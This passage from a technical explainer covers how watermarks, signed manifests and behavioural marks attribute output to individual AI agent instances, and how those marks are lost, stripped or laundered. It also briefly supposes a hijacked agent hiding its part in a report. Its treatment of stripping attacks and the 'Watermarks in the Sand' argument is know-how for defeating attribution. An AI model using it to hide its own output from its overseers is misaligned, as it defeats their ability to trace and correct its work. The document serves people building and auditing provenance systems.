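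OpenAI never deployed his scheme. According to Aaronson, one of its worries was that customers would dislike watermarks and switch to a competitor. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio. If B had run on an OpenAI model at that time, the manager could not have used the lack of a text watermark to judge whether B wrote the passage. This may change, because Anthropic says other large developers have signed the same EU code of practice and will introduce their own watermarks.

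Each provider will have its own key and perhaps its own method, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out Gemini. The manager might have to submit the report to several providers, each with its own rules about access.

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can avoid this. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May that it would release SynthID's text watermark for other developers, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* later presented a version for Transformers, a widely used library for running language models. A company using that version would hold the key, run the detector whenever it liked, and decide whether A, B and C should share one key.

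## Watermarks that carry an instance identifier

If the company runs its own model, the manager can use watermarks to find out whether A, B or C wrote a text. The test described so far checks whether a text fits a given key, so the company can give each instance its own key. Alternatively, all the instances can share one key, and each one's watermark can encode an identifier, called the *payload*.

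### One key for each instance

The company's software can compute B's key from a master key and B's session ID, so the company only needs to store the master key and a list of sessions. To trace the second half of the report, the manager runs the z-test once with each agent's key. B's text looks unmarked under A's key or C's, so if only B's key gives a high score, B probably chose most of the words.

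Each extra key adds another chance of a false match. At the earlier threshold of 3.09, a provider that tried a million keys on an unmarked text would get about 1,000 false matches. To bring the overall risk back to one in 1,000, the provider can allow each key only one false alarm in a billion, which means requiring a score of about 6.0. If 60% of the marked tokens are green, the expected score is still 0.2√T:

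```
0.2√T = 6.0, so T = 900
```

One key needed about 240 tokens. The length of text therefore grows much more slowly than the number of candidates:

| Candidates | False alarms allowed per key | Score needed | Tokens to catch half of marked texts | Tokens to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 240 | 550 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,000 | 3.4 | 290 | 630 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4.8 | 560 | 1,010 |
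| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 900 | 1,450 |

With three suspect sessions, the manager needs barely more text than with one. It makes sense to use ordinary logs to rule out sessions before running the test, as long as the real writer stays on the list.

The main drawback of separate keys is the amount of computation detection requires. Testing a 900-token text against a million keys takes 900 million checks, which is manageable for one disputed report but not for a provider that handles many requests and has billions of sessions. The provider would have to try every key even to find out whether its own model wrote a text. However, separate keys avoid the slight loss of variety that occurs when many responses share a key.

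### One key with a payload

The company needs 20 bits to give each of a million instances a different number, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. To put B's number into a green-list watermark, the software uses the hash to choose which of the 20 bits each token will carry. It boosts the green tokens if that bit is 1 and the red ones if it is 0. The checker groups the tokens by the bit they carry, then reads each bit as 1 if most of its tokens are green and 0 if most are red.

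Simple voting needs a lot of text. If 60% of the tokens have the intended colour, each bit needs about 190 votes for a 95% chance of decoding all 20 bits correctly, or about 3,800 tokens in total. A single wrong bit would change the identifier to another instance's.

An error-correcting code does better. It turns each 20-bit number into a longer string, chosen so that any two instances' strings differ in many places. The checker then looks for the instance whose string fits the text best, and a few wrong votes no longer matter. Information theory limits how well any such code can work. If a token has the intended colour with probability *q*, it can carry at most this many bits:

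```
1 + q·log₂(q) + (1−q)·log₂(1−q)
```

Dividing 20 by the result gives the minimum length:

| Share of tokens with the intended colour | Bits per token | Minimum tokens for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' news-like passages | 0.28 | 72 |
| 60%, as in the example of B's rewrite | 0.029 | 690 |
| 52%, as in the example of predictable code | 0.0012 | 17,000 |

Practical codes need more text than this, especially for short messages. Whatever the code, C's 60-token patch would carry at most 0.07 bits, while telling three agents apart takes about 1.6 bits.

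The payload also needs check bits to guard against false alarms. A decoder can produce a 20-bit number from any text, including text written by a person, and if the company has assigned nearly all the numbers, the result will usually match a real instance. With ten check bits, unmarked text passes about once in 1,000 times. This brings the total to 30 bits, which require at least 1,030 tokens at the 60% rate.

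That is close to the 900 tokens for a million separate keys, because a million random keys work like a code with a million random strings. A payload therefore saves computation but still requires a long text.

### When users pool their text

A watermark's payload can decode to the wrong identifier if someone combines text from several instances. Suppose instance A's identifier is 0011 and instance B's is 0101. The middle two bits differ, so a mixture could decode as 0111 or 0001, either of which might belong to an instance that had nothing to do with the text.

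*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) builds an identifier from a yes-or-no watermark that nobody without the key can distinguish from ordinary output. Each position in the identifier has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The software generates text in blocks, picks a position at random for each block, and marks the block with the key for that position's bit. For a 20-bit identifier, the checker tries 40 keys instead of the roughly one million it would need if each identifier had its own key. If two users have pooled their text, the checker may detect both keys' marks at some positions.

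The identifiers come from a *fingerprinting code*, which cryptographers developed to trace pirated copies. Its long strings are chosen so that a mixture of a few of them can still be traced to one of the contributors. If users pool their outputs and their group is within the size limit the code was designed for, the checker will almost certainly name at least one member and nobody outside the group. This guarantee holds even if users choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers, or edit the outputs, as long as enough blocks remain recognisable after editing.

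However, the checker might not name every member. If A and B wrote the report together, naming only A would be a correct result even if B wrote the wrong figure.

The method also needs a lot of text because each block must be long enough to pass a test by itself. Even a plain 20-bit identifier takes at least 20 blocks, or about 4,800 tokens at 240 tokens per block. Choosing positions at random raises the number of blocks, and the length of a fingerprinting code grows roughly with the square of the group size. The sales report would probably be too short. The guarantee is more relevant to someone who generates text in bulk, though the provider can still use the yes-or-no test on brief passages because it needs less text.

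### Marks in an agent's choice of actions

C's patch is too short to hold an identifier, but C may have taken dozens of steps to write it, such as searching for files, reading them and running tests. A *behavioural watermark* puts the signal into the agent's choice of steps, so it marks the record of actions, or *trajectory*, and not the finished file. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different trajectories can lead to the same patch, and that someone can rewrite the record without changing the patch. An engineer who has only the patch therefore can't test for the watermark. If she has a trajectory that carries C's mark, she still needs other evidence, such as a session link, that the patch came from it.

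The idea dates from the first version of *Agent Guide* in 2025. In this method, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it, the agent gives a probability for each possible action, and the software uses a secret key and the step number to choose which actions to favour. The checker then applies a z-test, as with green tokens. The researchers simulated social-media users with six personalities, who could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download, and ran each personality twice for 50 steps. All 12 marked runs had z-scores between 3.96 and 4.81, and the unmarked runs stayed below the threshold of 2.

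Twelve clean runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, though, since a true rate of 20% would still produce twelve clean runs about 7% of the time. The bias was probably also strong, since a score of 4.53 means the agent picked a favoured action in 41 of 50 steps instead of the expected 25. That may do little harm on simulated social media, but favouring the wrong action could make an agent fail at a task with a definite goal.

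### AgentMark: spelling out an identifier

AgentMark tries to avoid this damage by keeping the agent's stated probabilities. It also carries a payload, which could be an instance's number. Suppose B has three options for its next step: open A's draft (50%), rerun the script (30%) or search the web (20%). AgentMark arranges them in overlapping groups:

| Group | Chance of choosing the group | Bits it can carry |
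|---|---|---|
| Draft | 20% | 0 |
| Draft, script | 20% | 1 |
| Draft, script, web | 60% | 1 or 2 |

The secret key and the context determine the group, and the next payload bits determine the option within it. The key also scrambles the bits, so each option in the group is equally likely. The draft's total chance is 20%, plus half of 20%, plus a third of 60%, which equals the original 50%.

The payload has to survive gaps in the log, so each bit AgentMark sends records whether a random selection of the identifier's bits adds up to an odd or even number. Each bit sent gives one equation, and any 20 independent equations are enough to solve for a 20-bit identifier, whichever steps they come from. Extra equations serve as a check, because an unmarked log satisfies each one only by chance. In simulations in *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 1% of unmarked logs passed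 this check with eight extra equations, and none of 1,000 passed with 14.

The capacity depends on the task. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text, AgentMark carried about 1.2 bits per step. A 20-bit identifier would take about 17 steps, or 25 with ten spare bits, and successful runs averaged 19 steps. In ToolBench, where agents call web services, it carried 0.49 bits per step, so the same identifier would take 41 steps. Successful runs there averaged seven steps and carried about five bits. That is enough to distinguish about 30 instances, with no bits left for checking.

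Pooling several runs can supply the missing bits if all of them carry the same identifier. This works for a company's identifier, but separate instances have different identifiers, so their runs can't be pooled.

The checker also needs a detailed log, because it has to reproduce the context of each step and have the probabilities that the agent gave. When the researchers reworded the observations in ALFWorld logs without changing their meaning, the checker recovered the right bits from only 17% of steps.

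The evidence on task success conflicts. The original tests found almost no loss, with 89.3% of ALFWorld tasks solved with the mark and 89.5% without it. A biased method similar to Agent Guide solved only 78.8% and took a third more steps. But *Is This Your Agent?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that average success on customer-service tasks fell from 38% to 26% with AgentMark across 12 setups. One possible reason is that AgentMark preserves the probabilities the agent states when asked, which may not match how it would otherwise have behaved.

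### SeqWM: depending on recent actions, not step numbers

If someone deletes one action from an Agent Guide log, every later action gets the wrong step number, so the test compares it with the wrong set of favoured actions. SeqWM, introduced in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), solves this by choosing the favoured actions from the agent's last three actions. A deletion affects at most four overlapping sequences, and the test can still use the rest of the log.

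SeqWM draws eight favoured sets of actions at each step and gives an action a larger boost when more of the sets include it. To test a log, the checker scores it with the real key and with 1,000 random keys. If the log is unmarked, the real key should score no better than the random ones, so a 1% threshold gives at most 1% false alarms, whatever the agent's habits are. This test is sounder than an ordinary z-test, which assumes that the steps are independent.

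The tests covered three small models in each of ToolBench, ALFWorld and OASIS, a social-media simulation. The real key beat all the random keys in eight of the nine combinations and was in the top 1% in the ninth. Agent Guide didn't reach the 1% level in any combination.

These results seem to come from long logs. The size of the effect in ToolBench implies at least 380 scored steps, but a single run has at most six, so the researchers must have pooled dozens of runs. SeqWM also detects only whether a mark is present. To identify instances with it, the company would need a separate key for each, which would bring back the many-keys problem. An and colleagues say their method keeps agents useful, but their main results measure detection, not task success.

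### AgentAnchor: tying the mark to a session

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAnchor, which makes the most direct use of a session among these methods. At each step, the software computes a key from the owner's secret, the public session ID and a rough category for each of the last three observations. It then shifts the action probabilities to encode part of an 8-bit number that identifies one of 256 owners. Including the session ID makes it harder to study old logs and imitate the mark in a new one.

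The checker can't recover the session ID from the mark, but it can read the ID from the log and test whether the mark matches. If a log labelled as session 17 carries the expected mark, this supports the label, provided the company issued each ID only once. When the researchers replaced the session IDs in 50 ALFWorld logs, the checker detected no mark in any of them. If someone had removed the ID, the manager could in principle try every session on the company's list, but she would again be testing many keys.

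One run often isn't enough to identify the owner. The checker identified the owner in 42 of 50 ALFWorld runs but only 13 of 30 runs in WebShop, a simulated online store, and named nobody in the rest. With groups of five runs, it identified the owner every time. When 30% of the steps were missing, it didn't identify the owner from any single ALFWorld run, but it still did so from eight of ten groups.

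AgentAnchor changed the agent's behaviour considerably, moving an average of 38% of the probability from some actions to others at each marked step. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that marked agents do their tasks as well as unmarked ones.

### DASMark: agents that change over time

Agents may also acquire new memories, skills and instructions, which change how they act. DASMark, published by Zhong and colleagues in October 2026, is designed to keep an agent's identity readable despite these changes. It marks the short statement that an agent writes before a tool call, such as "Check account" or "Verify account". DASMark fixes the tool call first, so the mark doesn't affect that call.

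The researchers trained two small add-ons to a model to write these statements in two slightly different styles. Style 0 followed by style 1 stands for a 0, and the reverse order stands for a 1. A separate program scores the style of both statements and compares the scores. If a new memory shifts both scores by the same amount, the same statement still scores higher.

The checker recovered 94.8% of bits on average across three kinds of customer-service task and four ways of updating the agent. The headline figure of 98.5% was the best single result. Average task success was 40% for marked agents and 38% for unmarked agents. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate.

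Even at this accuracy, a 20-bit identifier would be read correctly only about a third of the time without error correction, assuming errors are independent. Each bit takes two statements, and the telecom runs averaged about five steps, so an average run could carry two bits, enough to distinguish four agents. Rewriting the statements reduced accuracy in the telecom tasks to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

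DASMark has an advantage if the log doesn't record the agent's action probabilities. When Zhong and colleagues had to re-estimate them, AgentMark's accuracy fell from 100% to between 12% and 71%, depending on the setup.

| Method | What it identifies | False alarms | Task success without and with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | Presence of the mark | 0 of 12 unmarked runs | Not measured; 89.5% and 78.8% for a similar method |
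| AgentMark | A number of any length | Under 1% with 8 spare bits | 89.5% and 89.3% in ALFWorld; 38% and 26% in customer service |
| SeqWM | Presence of the mark | At most 1% at the chosen threshold | Not in the main results |
| AgentAnchor | One of 256 owners | 0 of 80 unmarked runs | No claim of equal success |
| DASMark | A number of any length | Not in the main results | 38% and 40% in customer service |

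### Ownership marks

Many behavioural watermarks are meant to show who owns an agent, often because a competitor might copy it. Such a mark should be the same in every run, so A, B and C would all carry it, and telling them apart requires an instance mark that is different for each.

TrajMark encodes a six-bit deployment number in how a coding agent reads files. Before the agent opens a file, the software may switch it to another way of reading the same file. The file's name and a secret key determine which part of the number that choice carries. The checker recovered the right number from all 27 batches of runs, which covered three agent programs and three models. But Zeng and colleagues say a match doesn't attribute each run in the batch individually. Marked agents solved 26.9% of their tasks, compared with 26.3% for unmarked ones.

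TrajMark can also add extra reading steps, called seals here, whose form depends on the actions before them. These would help the manager more than the deployment number, since she could use them to check whether someone had edited C's log. In systematic tests of single edits, the seals exposed between 95.5% and 100% of the edits.

*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks an agent's actions only when a request contains the owner's secret code. The owner sends the suspected copy a normal-looking request with the code hidden in details such as a budget or a date. If the service runs the owner's agent, the agent recognises the code and chooses actions that encode a copyright message. Ordinary tasks are unaffected because nobody else can realistically produce a valid code. The method can show that a rival is reselling the company's agent, but it can't trace C's month-old patch, because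 C wasn't responding to such a request.

A signed log would usually be simpler for the manager than any of these marks. Zeng and colleagues themselves prefer cryptographic logs when a trusted logger can attach signatures and the reader can check them. Her company runs C, so it could add a run number to the record of C's actions and sign it without changing how C works.

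## How marks are lost, stripped or replaced by another tool

The sales report may have passed through several programs by the time the manager starts looking, and each could have damaged its marks. *Stripping* is the loss or removal of a mark that leaves an artifact without a stated origin. If an employee takes a screenshot of A's chart, the new image has no manifest, but a reader can at least see that its origin is unknown. *Laundering* means passing an artifact through another tool, model or account so that it appears to originate there. If the employee exports the chart from a photo editor that signs the new file without mentioning the original, the reader finds a valid manifest naming the editor.

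Stripping causes missed attribution, and laundering tends to cause false attribution. Both can happen without bad intent, since most of the examples below are things office workers and programmers do every day.

### What ordinary operations do to each mark

A manifest is useful only while it stays with its file, and *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two are easy to separate. Anthropic lists re-saving, format conversion and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its metadata. In TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a Sony spokesperson adds compression, screen recording and moving a file to a system that doesn't support the standard. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which one way of saving a video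 kept its credentials and another lost them.

Text loses its metadata even more easily. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards notes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that pasting text into an email or another document discards all of the original file's metadata. A statistical watermark stays in the pasted words but weakens as someone edits them.

| Operation | Signed manifest | Commit signature | Text watermark | Main evidence |
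|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saving | Often lost | Doesn't cover the new version | Survives | Anthropic; how the marks work |
| Screenshot | Lost | Lost | Survives if someone copies out the words | Anthropic; how the marks work |
| Copy and paste | Usually lost | Lost | Survives, though an excerpt may be too short to test | Edwards; Anthropic |
| Format conversion | Often lost | Doesn't cover the new file | Survives if the words stay the same | Anthropic; Sony in TV Technology |
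| Squash or rebase | Survives if the file stays identical | Lost or replaced | Survives | How Git builds commits |
| Paraphrase | No longer matches | Doesn't cover the new version | Weakens, and disappears in a full rewrite | Anthropic; a test with human paraphrasers |
| Translation | No longer matches | Doesn't cover the new version | Lost, but a translating model may add its own | Anthropic |

Much of this evidence is either a vendor's own account or an inference from how the mark works. Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word, and it gives no survival rates for edits in between.

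A rough calculation shows how quickly a text watermark might fade. The green-list test depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, while SynthID-Text's test depends on runs of five. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens at random, 81% of the pairs stay intact (0.9²) but only 59% of the runs of five (0.9⁵). The expected test score falls in proportion to the share that is intact, and it grows with the square root of the length. The text needed for the same score therefore grows with one divided by the square of that share:

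| Tokens replaced | Pairs intact | Text needed | Runs of five intact | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.5 times as much | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 64% | 2.4 times | 33% | 9.3 times |
| 33% | 44% | 5.1 times | 13% | 58 times |

Real editors do less damage than this because they change some sentences heavily and leave others alone, so longer runs of the original text survive. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues asked people to paraphrase watermarked passages thoroughly. They could still detect the watermark, but needed an average of 800 tokens to do so with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. The second half of a sales report might be long enough for that, but a single paragraph would be too short.

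### Rewriting history in Git

Git can't change a commit in place, because the commit's hash depends on everything in it. Tools that appear to edit history make new commits and leave the old ones behind.

*Rebasing* reapplies changes on top of a newer version of the project. Each new commit has a different parent, so the old signature wouldn't match, and Git leaves it out. Git copies the author line and the message. If someone rebases C's patch, the new commit still names Copilot and links to C's session, but it no longer has the signature that protected the link. If the person rebasing has set Git to sign automatically, the new commit has a valid signature from her key instead.

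*Squashing* combines several commits into one. If C made five commits and an employee added two corrections, the project's main history shows a single change with one author line after a squash. The link to C's session remains only if whoever writes the new commit message includes it, and even then nothing shows which lines came from C.

GitHub's website has buttons for squashing and rebasing commits. GitHub signs a squashed commit with its own key but leaves rebased copies unsigned, since it didn't create their content. Neither keeps the signature from Copilot's service.

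The original commits often still exist. GitHub keeps the commits from a proposed merge on that proposal's page, so the engineer can look there for C's signed originals. On a developer's own machine, Git by default keeps abandoned commits for 30 days and may then delete them, so the manager, who starts a month later, might be just too late.

Git can also identify a change without its signature. Its `patch-id` command computes a hash of the lines a commit adds and removes, ignoring line numbers and spacing. If the company had recorded this hash for each of C's patches, the engineer could find a rebased copy under any name. The method would fail after a squash, because squashing merges C's lines with other changes.

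### What social platforms do

The best measurements of stripping come from uploads of AI-generated images and videos to social media. Most of these measurements count how often a platform labels the upload as AI-generated. That doesn't show whether the upload's marks were preserved, because a platform can read a manifest, add a label and then delete the manifest.

In 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms. According to the report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, all eight stripped the marker, and only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description. The same year, the online publication Indicator made 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them.

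Labelling improved in 2026, but results vary widely. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit with more than 200 files from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) used 17 files from ten tools and checked the labels a day after uploading. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable marks.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's 2026 audit | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
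|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 files |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% can't all be progress, because the two tests used different tools, and Indicator found that the result depended on how the file was made and which device was used to upload it. Some files also lack the expected mark from the start. For example, Indicator found that Meta apparently didn't attach Content Credentials to images from its own generator.

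Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their files again, which makes their test the most useful one for tracing. Most of the original marks were gone, except for signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read, including Google's SynthID watermark in the pixels. TikTok consistently replaced the generator's record with its own accurate, signed statement that the content was AI-generated. The study is a preprint with few files per platform, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

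If the company posts A's chart on one of these platforms and the accountant saves it from there, the manifest will probably be missing, along with any session ID in it.

### Marks inside the image

Kodathala tested the QR code receipts in aiAuthZ against four other ways to mark an image. One was a detached signature, which covers the file's exact bytes as a manifest's hard binding does. The other three were invisible watermarks, including one of Kodathala's own that uses a secret key. Kodathala ran 25 trials of each method under each kind of damage, and the table shows the percentage that still passed the check.

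| Method | Untouched | JPEG compression, four levels | Half size | Screenshot | 10% crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR code with a secret-key tag | 92 | 92 at every level | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Keyed watermark | 100 | 100 at every level | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| *blind-watermark* library | 100 | 100 at three levels, 0 at the harshest | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| *invisible-watermark* library | 100 | 100 at two levels, 0 at the two harshest | 100 | 0 | 0 |
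| Detached signature | 100 | 0 at every level | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signature failed after every change, as it is designed to. The watermarks failed when a screenshot or crop shifted the picture, because their detectors look for the signal at fixed positions. A QR code has corner patterns that let the reader locate it after a shift, and enough redundant data to repair damage. Two of the 25 codes failed even on untouched images, so some failures came from the reading software. QR codes are visible, so the company might not want one on every chart.

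Newer watermarks do much better than the ones Kodathala chose. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that a neural network adds to the finished image. They simulated a screenshot and a 10% crop on 500 images, and the detector recovered at least 90% of the watermark's 256 bits from every one. At least under ordinary handling, a good image watermark is now much more durable than a manifest.

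### Soft binding: finding the manifest again

C2PA's answer to stripping is to store the manifest elsewhere and use the picture itself to find it. A *soft binding* is the watermark or fingerprint that makes this possible. For A's chart, it could work like this:

1. The platform generates an identifier and puts it into the chart as an invisible watermark.
2. It records the identifier and the watermarking method in the manifest, signs the manifest, and sends a copy to a lookup service.
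3. An employee takes a screenshot of the chart, which loses the attached manifest.
4. The accountant's program reads the identifier from the screenshot and sends it to the service.
5. The service returns the stored manifest, which may include A's session ID.

The manifest's hard binding won't match the screenshot because the bytes have changed, and C2PA doesn't allow a soft binding to replace it. The accountant therefore learns what the platform signed about the original chart, but she still has to check that nobody altered a number in the screenshot, ideally by comparing it with the original.

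For all this to work a month later, the service has to keep the manifest, the table linking identifiers to manifests, and a way to read the watermark the platform used. If the manifest contains only a random identifier, the company also needs its own log of which session requested it. If any of these is lost, the chart can no longer be traced, even if its watermark is intact. Keeping the original chart would also help.

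A *fingerprint* is computed from the content without changing it, so it also works for old files that nobody marked. The service compares the screenshot's fingerprint with those of every file it holds. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) stress in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that each comparison risks attaching the wrong record. If one comparison in ten million gives a false match, a service with a million files will return a false match for about one query in ten.

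One study tested 35 fingerprinting methods, with up to 98,985 images in the registry. At a strict false-match rate, the best method recognised 75.5% of the altered images, but its licensing rules out commercial use. The best method that a company could freely use recognised 65%. Most false matches came from near-copies in a catalogue of product photographs. A company's quarterly charts could cause the same problem, because consecutive charts may look so alike that a fingerprint lookup returns the wrong manifest.

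Watermarks can produce false matches too. The detector for TrustMark, an open image watermark, reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise checking for the identifier that the service expects. The arithmetic for a million possible identifiers is the same as for a million watermark keys. For a 256-bit mark, about 72% of the bits would have to agree to keep the overall risk of a chance match at one in a million. Pixel Seal's 90% agreement after a screenshot is well above that.

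The two methods also interfere with each other. With ISCC, an open standard for fingerprints, adding a watermark changed the fingerprint of 62% of images enough to prevent a match. The platform should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. When both methods were tested together, at least one succeeded on 69% of the altered images, so deliberate or accidental changes can still leave an image that neither method can trace.

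Soft binding helps less with the text of the report. Claude's watermark can't hold an identifier, and a watermark that can needs hundreds of tokens. It would be easier for the company to keep its agents' drafts and search them for the disputed passage, which would often find the source even after some editing.

### Laundering through another model or a person

Suppose an employee dislikes A's style and pastes the draft into a chatbot from another provider, which rewrites it and adds its own watermark. The rewrite replaces most of the word choices that carried the original watermark, so that watermark is lost. If the manager tests the result with both providers' detectors, only the second provider's detector reports a match.

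The match is correct because the second model did choose those words. But the wrong figure may have come through the rewrite unchanged, and the manager would then blame a chatbot that only passed it on. A light rewrite might leave both marks detectable, which would at least show her that two models were involved.

Manifests work better here if both tools support them. If the second tool opens A's draft as a file and lists it as an ingredient, the new manifest includes the old one, and the manager can follow the chain back to A. If the employee pastes the text instead, there is no file to list, and the second tool would accurately record that it created a new document.

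Code can also lose its mark when a person copies it. Suppose C proposes its patch and an employee copies the lines into her own commit. The new commit has her name and signature, and nothing in it identifies C. Unlike a squash, this leaves no earlier version of the commit to recover.

For some purposes, the employee's name is the right answer, since she reviewed the patch and chose to use it. But to find out whether C made other bad patches in the same session, the engineer needs a record of C's work. If the employee copied the patch exactly, its `patch-id` will match the one for C's proposal. If she changed it first, the engineer has to compare the text of the two patches and judge whether the resemblance is a coincidence.

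### When a valid manifest contradicts a watermark

Laundering can also leave the old mark in place next to the new one. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image can have both a valid manifest that presents it as a person's edit and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Programs that check one kind of mark don't check the other, so both tests pass.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and made four versions of each:

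| Watermark | Manifest | What a combined check should report |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No information |
| Pixel Seal | None | AI-generated, with no history |
| Pixel Seal | States that a model created the image | Both marks agree |
| Pixel Seal | States only that someone edited it in "PhotoEditor" | The marks conflict |

They also compressed, cropped or simulated screenshots of the watermarked images before adding the misleading manifest, which brought the total to 3,500. The signer left out the field that identifies an image as made by a model, so nobody had to forge a signature or steal a key. When the researchers submitted an example to the public Content Credentials checking site, it presented the image as a human edit.

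The researchers propose a cross-check in which a program validates the manifest, looks for a statement that AI was involved, and tests for the watermark. The program reports a conflict if the manifest is valid and doesn't mention AI but the watermark is present. It classified all 3,500 images correctly. The researchers also suggest that C2PA could require editing tools to look for a watermark before they sign, which would catch the omission earlier.

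The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew which one to look for. A real checker would need access to many providers' detectors. The researchers didn't test photographs with honest manifests, but false alarms probably wouldn't be a problem because a chance match on three-quarters of 256 bits is so unlikely. The checking site also showed a warning that their home-made certificate was unrecognised, which wouldn't appear if a trusted tool had signed the manifest. If a weaker watermark faded, only the misleading manifest would remain, and the cross-check would find no conflict.

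The marks can also conflict without anyone having lied. A model may have generated the image and a person may then have edited it, in which case both marks are accurate but the manifest is incomplete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate. For the manager, it would mean that the signed record omits an earlier stage of the chart, which she couldn't learn from either mark alone.

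### Can any watermark resist a determined attacker?

Everything so far concerns routine handling. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can be *strong*, meaning that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without noticeably harming the quality of the output. The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker can tell whether an altered text is still a good response to the original request.
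2. The attacker can make small random changes, and a reasonable share of them preserve the quality.
3. A long enough series of such changes can lead from one good response to almost any other.
4. The detector rarely flags text written without the key.

The first three premises imply that the attacker can eventually reach a nearly random choice among all the good responses, almost regardless of the starting text. The fourth implies that the detector will flag the result about as rarely as it flags unmarked text. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so a longer key or a cleverer pattern wouldn't help. In the researchers' experiments, a single attack removed three text watermarks, including the green list, with a small loss of quality.

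The first premise is easiest to question for specialised work. Someone who can't tell whether a sales figure is right may spoil a report while changing it. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging a text is usually easier than writing it, and that better models will make judging easier still. The third premise fails when there are very few good responses, as with a short patch. But a model with so few options also has almost no room for a watermark, so this exception doesn't make watermarking work for code.

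Another reply accepts the conclusion but holds that it matters little, because the argument allows for weaker watermarks that survive ordinary use, and removing them may take more effort than most people will make. Google DeepMind takes this view of its image watermark. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) write in *SynthID-Image* that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. For images, the limit also applies in practice. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that generative models can remove invisible watermarks from pixels, and they present their own robustness figures as evidence about routine processing only.

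Anthropic suggests that once someone has replaced every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That may be reasonable for labeling an essay, but it doesn't help the manager, because the wrong figure can survive a rewrite of all the words around it.

For most office work, the impossibility argument probably matters less than copy and paste. The argument becomes important if an attacker has hijacked B and wants to hide B's part in the report. Since it applies only to marks inside the text, the company should then rely on records that B can't change, such as drafts stored by the platform.

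### What a missing mark shows

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". This rule is sound for a file of unknown history. According to Paquin, a member of C2PA's technical working group, a file may lack credentials because someone removed them, a format didn't support them, or its maker never added any. Newsrooms follow a similar rule. The chair of a media-provenance committee told TV Technology that unsigned footage isn't automatically suspicious, though it may need more manual checks.

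Inside the company, a missing mark can say more, because the manager may know how often B's work gets a mark and how often the mark survives. Let *p* be the chance that B made the artifact, before anyone tests it. Let *r* be the chance that B's work, if it took the same route, would still show B's mark. If nobody else's work shows that mark, the chance that B made an artifact without it is:

```
p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)
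```

With three equally likely agents, *p* is one in three. The values of *r* here are only illustrations:

| Route | r | Chance that B made it, if B's mark is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone saved the file from a platform that strips manifests | 0% | 33% |
| Someone lightly edited a long passage with B's watermark | 60% | 17% |
| The file never left a store where the platform signs everything | 95% | 2% |

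In the first case, the manager learns nothing from the missing mark. In the last, she can almost rule out B, provided B had no way to save an unsigned file.

*r* has to reflect who might have handled the artifact. If an attacker controlled B and knew about the mark, *r* could be close to zero even if the mark survives compression well. A missing mark would then do almost nothing to clear B. Edwards expects lawyers to argue over absent watermarks whichever way suits their clients, and without evidence about *r*, a court would have little basis for choosing between them.

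The manager should also ask when the mark disappeared. If the chart has a valid manifest in the company's Friday backup but none in Monday's copy, she can limit her search to whoever handled the file over the weekend. She can still get the session ID from Friday's copy.

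## Marks that point to the wrong agent

A false match does the most harm when the manager uses a mark to assign blame. If she only wants to find the fault, she reads through A's session, sees the right figure there, and moves on to B. But she may skip that check when she is looking for someone to blame, and the employee who runs A then gets a warning for B's mistake.

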